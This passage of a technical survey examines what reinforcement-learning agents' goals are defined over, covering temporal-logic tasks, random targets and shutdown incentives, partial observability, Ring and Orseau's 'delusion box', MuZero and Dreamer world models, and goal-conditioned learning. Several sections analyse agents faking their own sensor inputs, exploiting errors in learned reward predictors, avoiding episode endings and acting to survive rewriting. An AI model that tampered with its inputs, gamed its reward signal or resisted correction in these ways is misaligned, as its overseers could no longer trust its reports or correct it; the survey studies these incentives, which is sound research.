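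Alamdari and colleagues add other agents' expected rewards to the agent's own. In a version of the box task where two agents act at the same time, an agent that ignored the other left with the key and scored −24, while the other scored −123. If the first agent returned the key, it scored −25 and the other scored −33. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the other's by 90, so any weight above 1/90 on the other's reward is enough to make the first agent return it. This method can give an agent a reason never to finish, because the penalty for its effect on others arrives only at the end.

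### A target chosen at random

Turner and colleagues' counting result also applies to completable tasks if the designer picks the target at random. In the earlier example, the agent presses "stop", which leads to a dark screen, or "go", which lets it make the screen red or blue. If its task is "eventually show X", and X is equally likely to be dark, red or blue, then "go" is best for two of the three targets, the same 2/3 as for random rewards over the last screen. With ten colours instead of two, "go" would be best for ten of eleven targets. The result carries over because a task with one target is a reward function that gives 1 to one final screen and 0 to the rest, and choosing a different target shuffles those numbers.

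The result weakens if several screens can count as success. If each of the three screens is independently a target with probability 1/2, "go" is strictly better in three of the eight possible cases and "stop" is strictly better in one. In the other four, the agent is indifferent because both buttons can lead to success or neither can.

A random prohibition can favour shutdown, whereas a random target to reach favours staying on. If the task is "never show X", the agent can satisfy it after "go" whichever of the three screens X is, and after "stop" it fails only if X is dark. So "go" is strictly better when X is dark, and the agent is indifferent when X is red or blue. But if the agent sometimes presses the wrong colour, "stop" becomes the better choice when X is red or blue, because the screen stays dark after "stop".

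The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical about random goals in general. Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* concludes that we should give an agent with random desires no better than even odds of making choices that promote its survival or gain it resources. The draft does find a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later, which fits "go" in the example, and a bias towards choices that leave less to chance. The abstract of Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* also reports the bias towards leaving less to chance. Neither bias is the same as wanting resources, but a robot in an unreliable world will often need resources to leave less to chance.

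### What experiments have measured

No published experiment seems to have measured whether agents trained on temporal-logic tasks gather resources they don't need. According to Bacchiani, researchers usually report the satisfaction probability and the ordinary task reward. A robot could score perfectly on both while collecting more batteries than its task required.

The closest experiments concern side effects. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) uses existing grid worlds designed for safety tests, including one where the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing it somewhere it can't be retrieved. The rewards include 100 for reaching the goal and 100 for never incurring a penalty over the box's position. The reward formula specifies this side effect, so the experiment tests whether an agent can learn to avoid a listed harm but not what it does about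 unlisted ones.

The incentives in the table therefore come from the calculations above, not from observed behaviour.

| Task | Incentive | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eventually deliver, with success uncertain | Take anything that improves the odds | 0.99 beats 0.95 |
| Eventually deliver, with success certain either way | None, but nothing forbids taking more | Both plans score 1 |
| Eventually deliver, with no way to be sure it happened | Keep checking, and gather resources to do so | Each check adds a little certainty |
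| Always keep the vase intact | Protect it for as long as any risk remains | Survival needs risks with a finite sum |
| Serve every request | Prevent requests | With no requests, the formula is true |
| Deliver before a deadline | Take only what helps in time | Later actions can't change the result |
| Reach a required probability | None if a modest plan is enough, but larger plans are also acceptable | The threshold doesn't choose between acceptable plans |
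| Deliver without taking named resources | Take resources that the clause doesn't name | Only the listed ones lower the score |

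## What are values defined over when the agent cannot see the state?

The coffee robot has a reason to keep checking its delivery because it sees the office only through a camera. If it could see the true state of the office, one look would tell it whether the colleague had the right cup. Most agents outside simulations have the same limitation. Their task may be to bring about a state of the world, but they can base their actions only on a history of observations.

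### Hidden states and beliefs

The standard model of an agent that cannot see the state is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of possible observations and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The reward is still a function $R(s,a)$ of the true state and the action, but the agent never sees $s$.

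Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot in an office building where many corridors look alike. If the robot acts only on its latest observation, it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. To do better, it needs memory. One form of memory is a belief state $b$, which assigns each world state a probability. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

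$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s Tr(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum is the chance that the world has moved to $s'$, the factor $O$ is the probability of the observation given $s'$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Once the agent has its belief state, no earlier observation or action adds anything to what it knows about the present state. Beliefs therefore form an MDP of their own, with reward

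$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that this looks strange, because the agent appears to earn a reward merely for believing that things are good. They reply that $\rho$ is the agent's true expected reward because the agent updates its belief with a correct model of the world, so their argument doesn't hold when the model is wrong.

### The tiger problem

In Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example, an agent stands in front of two closed doors. One hides a tiger and the other a prize. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger behind the correct door 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

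| Growls so far | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right door |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | −45 |
| Left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| Left, left | 0.97 | 6.7 |
| Left, right | 0.50 | −45 |

The third row comes from $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)\approx 0.97$ and $0.97\times 10-0.03\times 100\approx 6.7$. Over a long run of games, the best plan is to listen until the agent has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, and then open the opposite door. This takes about 2.7 listens on average, so the agent gains about 4 per door. If listening is only 65% accurate, the agent needs a difference of five growls before opening a door.

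The reward depends only on where the tiger is and what the agent does. Yet a change in the agent's evidence raises the value of opening the right door from −45 to 6.7, even though the tiger has not moved.

Values of this kind over histories are far from arbitrary. Ten growls can come in 1,024 different orders, but only the difference between the number of growls on each side matters, so they lead to at most 11 different beliefs. A goal over observation histories could assign a different value to each of the 1,024 orders. The fact that an agent acts on its history therefore doesn't justify treating its goal as a random draw from all goals over histories, as the counting arguments did.

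### Evidence or object of value

Two quite different agents can have a value function over histories. If $u$ is the agent's utility function and $h$ is its history so far, the two possibilities are

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(s_0,\ldots,s_T)\mid h\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad V(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[u(o_1,\ldots,o_T)\mid h\big].$$

An agent that can't see the state may value what happens in the world and use its history as evidence, or it may value the observations themselves. You can't tell which from the form of the value function. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, note that even a reward over hidden states becomes, from the agent's perspective, a reward over histories, $R(h,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}[R(s,a)]$. Bowling and colleagues define a goal as a preference over action-observation histories, which covers both cases.

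A goal about the world and a goal about observations can lead to different behavior when the link between the observations and the world changes. Suppose the camera shows the colleague holding a full cup, and the robot then learns that somebody has been feeding it a recording. If its goal is about cups, it now has a reason to go and look, because the footage is no longer good evidence. If its goal is about footage, the discovery doesn't affect whether the goal has been met.

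The same test works on the tiger problem. Add a switch that plays a growl from the left wherever the tiger is. An agent that wants the prize and knows about the switch gains nothing by using it, because the played growl is equally likely in both states and so leaves its belief that the tiger is on the left at 0.5. An agent whose goal is to hear two growls from the left will flip the switch. If a prize-seeking agent doesn't know about the switch, two played growls would raise its belief to 0.97, and it would open a door at an average loss of 45. That would be a mistake by its own standard, so it would have a reason to avoid the switch once it found out.

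While the sensors work and nobody can tamper with them, the two goals can lead to exactly the same behaviour.

### The delusion box

The best-known theoretical agent that acts on its whole history is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which considers every computable environment that fits its history and gives more weight to simpler ones. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* divides each of the agent's inputs into a regular part and a reward. The agent therefore receives reward as an input, like a picture or a sound, and AIXI plans to receive as much of it as possible.

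Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, ask what such an agent does if it can alter its own inputs. Their "delusion box" sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At every step, the agent can give the box a program that replaces the incoming observation with another. The coffee robot, for example, could use the box to play its own recording to the camera.

A reward-maximising agent programs the box to show the highest reward, 1, for ever. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to having such a box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least $P$, and not using it is worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, so the agent uses it once

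$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent has to be two thirds sure that the box exists.

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent earns utility once, when it reaches its goal, and each step of delay halves that utility. Suppose an honest delivery takes ten steps and faking the image takes one. The agent then uses the box if it thinks the probability that the box works is above $2^{1-10}$, or 1 in 512. This result depends on defining the goal as a function of the observations only. A robot whose goal was about the colleague's cup would have no reason to fake the image.

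A third agent, which earns utility for predicting its next input, uses the box to make its inputs predictable. The fourth, a knowledge-seeking agent, doesn't use it consistently. Its utility also depends on the history, but increases with the number of hypotheses about the world that the history rules out. The history includes the program the agent gave the box, so an image produced by that program rules out very little about the world beyond the box. Whether an agent with a utility function over histories deceives itself therefore depends partly on whether faked inputs count as much as real ones.

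Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, in a simple case where the only possible rewrite turns the agent into one that always earns 0. Because the box supplies a reward of 1 at every step, the agent can lose reward only if its code is rewritten, so the optimal reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive. It can fake the reward without changing its other inputs and so keep watching for threats, whereas the goal-seeker and the predictor have to replace their observations and can't. This argument derives the incentive to survive from one particular goal, without counting how many goals would produce it. Ring and Orseau offer these results as informal arguments, and the survival result covers only agents that already know their environment.

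One proposed remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its inputs. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls this the natural way to avoid the problem, and accepts that it requires the agent to have an accurate model. It argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first. For example, a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may die trying to dry their hair.

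*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes the reward channel and gives AIXI a utility function over whole histories. Some utility functions then have no optimal policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time at step $n$ is worth $1-1/n$ and never pressing it is worth 0, the agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. The paper rules out such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so that histories which agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. An agent without a reward channel could still care about either cups or footage, because a utility function over histories can express the expected number of full cups or the number of images of them.

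### Learned memories

Computing a belief state requires knowing the possible world states and the probabilities that govern them. Agents without this knowledge usually learn a summary of their history. A recurrent neural network stores its summary as a vector of numbers, which it updates after every action and observation. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, instead reads a long window of past inputs directly.

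Many methods train the memory to predict future observations. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* trains it on reward alone. Its agent has a finite set of internal states. At each step, one network $\nu$ chooses the next internal state $S_t$ from the last one, the last action and the new observation, and another network $\varphi$ chooses the action from $S_t$. If $R_{t:H}$ is the reward from step $t$ to the end of the episode, the direction in which to change both networks is the average of

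$$\sum_{t} R_{t:H}\,\big[\nabla\log \nu(S_t\mid S_{t-1},A_{t-1},O_t) + \nabla\log \varphi(A_t\mid S_t)\big].$$

Training therefore treats a change of memory like an action and makes it more likely when high reward follows. The paper proves that over $K$ episodes the average squared size of this gradient shrinks at least as fast as a constant times $1/\sqrt K$, so training approaches a policy that small changes can't improve, though it may not be the best one.

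The method learned better policies than two prediction-based methods on all five test tasks, with a million steps of training and ten random seeds for each. The tasks were small, including a maze with 11 positions but only 7 different observations, and a pole-balancing task where the agent could observe only speeds. The method's scores also fluctuated more during training on some tasks.

A memory trained this way need not describe the world. In the tiger problem, an agent can act optimally with a memory that records only sounds, as the number of left growls minus the number of right growls. The agent could have learned to want the prize, or to wait until one side leads by two growls and then open the other door. Both goals produce optimal behavior as long as the growls come from a tiger.

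### Critics that see the true state

Many reinforcement learning algorithms train an agent as two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow, a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected. Because only the actor is needed after training, designers who train in a simulator often give the critic the simulator's true state as input.

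Baisero and Amato prove that a critic given only the state is generally unsound if the actor has a memory. In one of their test tasks, the agent reaches a fork where one path leads to heaven and the other to hell, and it can first visit a priest to find out which is which. Suppose heaven is worth 1 and hell −1. At the fork, an agent that has visited the priest can expect 1 and one that hasn't can expect 0. The state, which consists of the agent's position and heaven's, is the same in both cases. If the agent has visited the priest half of the times it reaches the fork, a state-only critic learns a value of 0.5 there, so its estimate is no higher when the agent knows the way to heaven.

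The general proof takes two histories that give the agent the same belief about the state but lead it to behave differently. The histories have different values, but the average state value under that belief is the same for both, so that average must be wrong for at least one of them. In most cases a state-only value isn't even well defined, because it requires a fixed probability of each history given the state, and that probability changes with how long the agent has been acting.

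Giving the critic the history as well as the state solves both problems, because

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{s\mid h}\big[V(h,s)\big].$$

On average, then, the actor receives the same training signal as it would from a perfect critic that sees only the history. Showing the critic the true state doesn't make the agent's objective depend on states any more than the reward already did. Baisero and Amato argue that a state drawn at random from the agent's belief would work as well as the true one.

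They compared the critics on eight navigation tasks, with 20 runs for each method. The state-only critic did well on one task, failed completely on four, settled slowly on poor behaviour in two, and collapsed during training on the other. The critic with both inputs was among the best on every task and was the only one to solve the two heaven-and-hell tasks.

Later work reduced the computation this method requires. A critic that reads the history normally needs a memory of its own. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, prove that the critic can instead read the actor's memory together with the true state. The critic needs both inputs because the actor's memory determines what the agent will do and the state determines how the world will respond, and it needs nothing else from the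 history.

They tested this on a simulated drone that had ten seconds to get within 20 cm of another drone, using only an onboard camera. The new critic learned faster than one with its own memory and did at least as well in the end. A state-only critic was just as good in an open arena, but slightly worse when a wall could hide the target. Even so, the pursuer hit the wall in roughly 35% to 40% of episodes with every critic that learned the task. In *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) prove for a simpler class of critics that seeing the state removes the error that arises when one memory stands for several different beliefs. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) show that giving the critic any extra signal that depends on the state leaves the gradient unbiased, and that a well-chosen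 signal can do better than the full state.

A critic that has too little information can make learning go wrong even when the actor could do well without memory. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) studies an agent that has to keep one variable near zero while a hidden variable disturbs it. The best memoryless rule has a cost only 10.4% higher than the ideal controller's, but learning tends towards a rule with a cost 35% higher than the best memoryless rule's. The critic can't attribute the disturbances to the hidden variable, so it greatly overestimates the cost of being away from zero, and the actor overreacts. All six runs that started at the best memoryless rule moved away from it. In Gözel's experiments with neural networks, adding memory didn't help, but counting more steps of actual cost before relying on the critic's estimate did.

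### What an agent without memory cannot care about

A memoryless policy does the same thing after any two histories that end in the same observation, so it can't respond to any difference between them. It can't keep a promise, honour a request that is no longer visible, or take into account that it has already asked the priest. In the tiger problem, it can use only the latest growl. Opening a door after a single growl loses 6.5 on average, so the best it can do is listen forever, with a reward of −1 per step, while the agent with a counter earns about 1.1 per step.

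A policy without memory can respond to past events only if the current observation shows some record of them. For example, if colleagues write their coffee requests on a whiteboard in view of the camera, a robot without memory can fill them all. An agent with some memory may still remember too little. Agents that saw only their last two or four actions and observations did poorly on most of Baisero and Amato's tasks, and a transformer can't respond to anything that has dropped out of its context window.

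An agent that cannot see the state learns to value an average. Kara (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation for Non-Markov Processes*, proves that under certain conditions, a standard method for estimating a policy's value still converges when the process has hidden memory. It converges to the estimates for a different, memoryless process with the same long-run averages. For example, the coffee robot that earns 0.2 per delivery on average learns the value of delivering coffee in an imaginary office where every delivery is worth 0.2.

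The agent's own data may not reveal the error. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, describe a maze in which the agent sees a cue and can then wait or run to the end. On one theory, what it finds at the end matches the cue, and on the other it is random. If the agent always waits, both theories predict the same data, so no amount of data changes the odds between them, but one run after seeing a cue could. Their practical example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The records will never show whether lateness persists, because the planner never ships on that route right after a late delivery.

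## What do learned world models predict reward from?

An agent that builds a memory from its observations can also learn a *world model*, which predicts how that memory will change when the agent acts. Some agents use the model to look ahead before acting, and others practise inside it instead of in the real environment. The model also has to predict rewards so that the agent can compare imagined futures. It predicts them from a latent state, an internal vector that it computes from past inputs.

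### How MuZero looks ahead

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built MuZero, a program that learned three board games and 57 Atari video games without knowing their rules. It has three parts, all neural networks:

- The **encoder** turns recent observations into a first latent state $z^0$.
- The **dynamics function** takes a latent state and a candidate action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: $(r^k, z^k) = g(z^{k-1}, a^k)$.
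- The **prediction function** takes a latent state and returns a policy (a probability for each action) and a value: $(p^k, v^k) = f(z^k)$.

To choose a move, MuZero encodes what it has just observed and runs a tree search inside the model, with 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation favors actions that scored well in earlier simulations, that the policy rates as likely, or that the search has rarely tried. It then adds one new latent state to the tree and scores the whole line of play. With the Atari discount factor of 0.997, a line with predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1 and a predicted value of 5 at the end scores $0.997^2 \times 1 + 0.997^3 \times 5$, about 5.95. The model predicts the rewards and the value in this sum, and only the encoder's input comes from the real game.

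During training, the program encodes a point in a recorded game and runs the dynamics function for five steps, using the actions the agent took from there. At each step, it compares the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted value with the return that followed, and the predicted policy with the policy produced by the search. It adjusts all three networks together to reduce these errors.

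This procedure doesn't require the latent state to match the world, or even to hold enough information to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that it has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". The model doesn't contain explicit rules either. MuZero checks the legality of moves only in the current position, and its search can continue past the end of a game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same value. It still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules, at chess, shogi and Go, and beat the best previous Atari program in 42 of the 57 games.

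### Two offices with one latent state

Suppose the coffee robot earns a reward only for deliveries. On the way to the colleague it passes a vase, which it knocks over 30% of the time. A broken vase never affects later rewards. Two offices that differ only in whether the vase is broken therefore offer the same rewards for every sequence of actions, so they have the same values and best actions. MuZero's encoder can give both offices the same latent state without raising the training error.

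*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) explains when an inaccurate model is good enough. Given a set of policies and a set of functions $v$ that assign a number to each state, two models are *value equivalent* if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and every $v$ in those sets. The Bellman update is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average of $v$ over the next states.

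Three models of the office have the vase break 30% of the time, never and always. If every $v$ in the set gives the broken and the intact office the same number, say 5, the average is 5 in all three models, so they are value equivalent. If the set also includes a function that gives 1 to the intact office and 0 to the broken one, that function's averages are 0.7, 1 and 0, and only the first model matches the real office, where the vase breaks 30% of the time.

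Grimm and colleagues prove that the collection of equivalent models shrinks as the sets of policies and functions grow, until only the true model remains. An environment with 10 states and 3 actions has 270 free transition probabilities. Requiring correct updates for five independent functions, under three policies that choose different actions in every state, can still leave 150 of them free.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) says it helps that such models can ignore details irrelevant to the task, because a network has limited capacity. But an agent that plans over these latent states can't prefer the office with the intact vase to the one with the broken vase, because its model doesn't distinguish them. If the designer later adds a penalty for broken vases, training a new reward predictor on the old latent states won't be enough, because the encoder discards whether the vase is broken.

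Some later variants of MuZero constrain the latent state more. EfficientZero, described in *Reinforcement Learning*, also penalises any difference between the latent state the model predicts and the one it computes at the next step. This makes the latent states consistent, but an encoder that ignores the vase at every step satisfies this constraint too.

### How Dreamer practises

The Dreamer series of agents takes a different approach, and asks its world model to reproduce the agent's observations. The latent state of the third version, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, has two parts. One is a recurrent memory $m_t$, which carries information from the past. The other is $z_t$, a random sample that encodes the current image $x_t$:

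$$m_t = f(m_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z \mid m_t, x_t), \qquad \hat r_t \sim p(r \mid m_t, z_t).$$

The last expression is the reward head, a small network that predicts the reward from both parts. Other small networks reconstruct the image and predict whether the episode will continue. Another learns to predict $z_t$ from the memory alone, so the model can run forward without images.

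The agent's policy trains on these imagined runs. Each one starts from a latent state the model computed from real experience. The policy picks actions, the model predicts the latent states that follow, the reward head predicts the reward for each, and a critic estimates the reward beyond the 16-step horizon. In the real environment, the policy acts without search.

Dreamer is trained to reconstruct its camera image from its latent state, so a vase in view tends to end up in that state whether or not it affects the reward. An earlier version of *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on 14 tasks that stopped either the image errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on the image errors. Dreamer did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It was also the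 first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-made curriculum, and every trained copy found one within 100 million steps.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded human Minecraft play, without access to the game. They turned events in the recordings into rewards for 20 tasks, trained a reward head to predict them, and then improved the policy on play generated by the world model. In 1,000 hour-long test episodes, the agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. A large pretrained vision-language model trained to copy the human players made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

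When a person played inside the model, it simulated 14 of 16 Minecraft tasks correctly, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. Its main weakness was memory. Scenes stayed consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes changed over time.

### What the reward head's domain is

The predicted reward is Markovian in the latent state, because the reward head or dynamics function has no other information about the past. But the model computes the latent state from earlier observations and actions, so the predicted reward is also a function of the action-observation history. It is a function of the world state only if all histories that end in the same world state lead to the same prediction.

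For the coffee robot, a good model should fail that last condition. If somebody asked for coffee five minutes ago, a recurrent memory can keep a trace of the request, and the reward head can use that trace to predict a reward for delivering the coffee. The trace has the same function as the bit that made the coffee reward Markovian, but nobody labelled it or knows where it is in the vector.

Designers decide how much history a world model receives. MuZero's encoder reads the last 8 board positions in Go and shogi, but the last 100 in chess, because it needs them to predict draws. A chess game can be drawn because a position has occurred three times, or because fifty moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, and the current position alone shows neither. For Atari, the encoder reads the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, since some actions have no visible effect. Its reward predictions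 can therefore depend on past actions as well as observations.

Dreamer 4 reads 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of video at 20 frames per second, together with a code for the current task. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond, so the agent can't remember its progress from this video alone. During tests, a fixed sequence of task prompts leads it from one item to the next, much as a reward machine tracks stages outside the policy. Newt, from *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, receives its tasks as language instructions.

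The length of the model's history also matters if the coffee robot plays a recording of a delivery to its own camera, as with the delusion box. If its encoder reads only 32 frames, then after 32 frames of the recording, the robot's inputs can be identical to those after a real delivery, and so can the predicted reward. A robot with a longer memory could still represent that it installed the recording, but training would teach the reward head to use that fact only if the real reward had sometimes differed between recorded and real deliveries. If the training code computes rewards from the camera, the recording does earn the reward, and an accurate reward head will predict it.

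Counting arguments depend just as much on what the latent state contains. A record of every button press was enough to remove the preference for "go", even though the record was never read. MuZero's training doesn't encourage the encoder to keep a record that never affects reward, but it doesn't penalise one either. We therefore can't determine an agent's goal domain from its network diagram, and have to test what the latent state tracks.

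### What the models learn

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 copies of MuZero on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence actually earned. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect. The errors grew with the number of steps, even for the agent's own policy, and were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. On the two control tasks, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies the same agent learned later.

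This limits what planning can find. When He and colleagues let the search explore without the learned policy to suggest moves, it failed completely in Breakout and in a spacecraft-landing task. In a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, it did much worse than the same search with a perfect model. With the policy's suggestions, planning improved on the policy in the landing and pole-balancing tasks, but not in Breakout. He and colleagues conclude that the policy keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is accurate.

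In Go, by contrast, Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played as well as a program with a perfect model even when it searched for 10 seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. That search also used the learned policy, so the two results are compatible.

An agent can also earn high rewards with a world model that predicts its own latent states badly. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) call a model *faithful* if it gives different world states different latent states, and if the next latent state it predicts matches the encoding of the actual next world state. They tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 (which learns from rewards but doesn't reconstruct images) and LeWM (which learns without rewards and plans afterwards). The table gives some of their results for a task where a cart has to swing a pole upright. The middle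 column is the share of the variation in the real latent states that the model's predictions explained after 30 steps.

| Model and input | Variation explained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, true state | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and the true speeds | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM, true state | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM, one image and the true speeds | 94.4% | 195 |

When given images, TD-MPC2 made nearly useless long-horizon predictions but received almost as much reward as when given the true state. LeWM predicted far more accurately but failed the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks may compensate for errors in its dynamics model. They describe their results as counterexamples from three simple tasks, which show that success doesn't imply an accurate model but don't show how often agents succeed without one.

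The same study also provides some evidence that latent states track the world while the model is still receiving images. A separate network could usually recover positions from the latent state with 0 to 7% of the error of a chance baseline, and speeds with 3 to 22%. So a reward head may receive a fairly good description of the present but a poor one of the imagined future.

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found more structure in two models that learn to predict the images of Atari games. In Breakout, a linear formula recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly from the models' internal states, but this is weak evidence because it did nearly as well from the raw pixels. The ball's position is a better test because the formula failed to recover it from raw pixels. From the internal states, the formula explained 81% to 85% of the variation in the ball's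 horizontal position and less than 60% in its vertical position. In Pong, it explained at least 95% of the variation in the ball's position.

Zhang also shifted one model's internal state along the direction that encoded each quantity, and larger shifts changed the model's predictions more. A large enough shift in almost any direction might do that, so the probes are stronger evidence than the shifts. Neither test measures which parts of the latent state a reward head uses.

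### Planning against one's own reward predictor

An agent that picks the plan with the highest predicted reward tends to pick plans whose reward its model overestimates. Suppose it compares 100 familiar plans, each with a true reward of 1, and 100 unfamiliar plans, each with a true reward of 0. Its prediction errors are random, with a typical size of 0.1 for the familiar plans and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest prediction will be about 1.25 among the familiar plans and about 2.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the agent will usually choose a plan with no reward. More search makes this worse, because it finds more plans with overestimated rewards.

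*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real environment. The paper proves that exploitability is essentially unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from, and derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a weaker form of it. Long plans are riskier partly because errors build up. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) notes that a mistake in encoding the observation grows as it passes through every later stage of the model.

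Short plans can work well. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns over 30 test episodes of a task where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself up. The paper attributes this to its agent planning only a few steps ahead and replanning at every step.

Designers also restrict which plans the agent considers. Dreamer 4's training penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy that imitates the human players. It also leaves recordings selected for their successes out of the data that teaches the model how the game behaves, because they would make the imagined games go too well. *Dream to Remember* (2026) stops an imagined run once a classifier on latent states is 90% confident that the robot has finished its task, so that the policy can't keep collecting reward afterwards. The paper trains no reward predictor for a second world model, because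 that model isn't accurate enough to use for improving a policy.

Another remedy is to train the reward head on imagined latent states as well. A reward head normally learns from latent states that include information from real images, but then has to score states that the model has imagined. *Perception into Imagination* (2026) also runs the model forward along recorded actions without images, and trains the reward head to predict the rewards those actions earned.

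Acting in the real environment corrects some errors. If MuZero picks a plan it has overrated and earns little, the result goes into its training data and its prediction for that plan falls. Dreamer 4 can't correct itself this way because it learns only from recordings, so its penalty for straying from human play matters more.

This correction works only for errors that show up in the reward. If the reward signal rewards the wrong thing, more experience makes the agent better at predicting and pursuing that signal.

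An accurate predictor can also give the agent a reason to keep an episode going. Dreamer counts all rewards after a predicted ending as 0. If the reward head predicts 0.1 for each step that the episode continues, continuing is worth about $0.1/0.003 \approx 33$ at Dreamer's discount factor of 0.997, and ending is worth 0. The agent will avoid the ending if it can, as long as its model predicts what leads there. This incentive comes from positive rewards and how Dreamer handles endings, so it exists whether the latent state describes the office or only the last few seconds of video.

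## What happens when the goal is given as a state to reach?

In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the designer gives the agent a target, such as a place in a maze or a position for a box, and rewards it for getting there. The designer therefore decides in advance what the reward depends on, whereas we have to test a world model's latent state to find out what its reward predictions depend on. Few training methods come as close to ensuring that an agent's goals are defined over world states. Goal-conditioned training also gives "most goals" a concrete meaning, because the training code has to draw its targets from some distribution.

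### One policy for many targets

Schaul and colleagues proposed the usual design in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (2015). The policy $\pi(s,g)$ picks an action from the current state $s$ and the target $g$, and the value function $V(s,g)$ estimates the return from $s$ when $g$ is the target. A single network handles every target, so what it learns about reaching one desk carries over to the desk beside it. The reward is usually

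$$r_g(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s \text{ meets the target } g,\\ -1 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and the target stays the same for the whole episode.

An agent learns almost nothing from this reward until it first succeeds. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a game in which the state is a row of bits, each action flips one bit, and the target is a random row. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an agent that starts out acting at random will practically never reach the target and will get −1 at every step.

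### Learning from failed attempts

Hindsight Experience Replay trains on a failed attempt as if the agent had been aiming for the state where it ended up. For example, if the agent has to turn 0000 into 1111 by flipping bits and ends at 1100 after four flips, the replay treats 1100 as the target.

| Step | Row before | Bit flipped | Row after | Reward, target 1111 | Reward, target 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
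| 1 | 0000 | first | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1000 | third | 1010 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1010 | third | 1000 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1000 | second | 1100 | −1 | 0 |

The program stores the attempt with both sets of rewards. If the game ends on arrival and there is no discounting, Q-learning on the last row of the table gives flipping the second bit at 1000 a value of 0 when the target is 1100. Flipping the first bit at 0000 leads to 1000, so it is worth −1. Flipping the third bit at 1000 is worth −2, because the agent then has to flip it back. The agent therefore learns to reach 1100 in two flips, although the recorded attempt took four.

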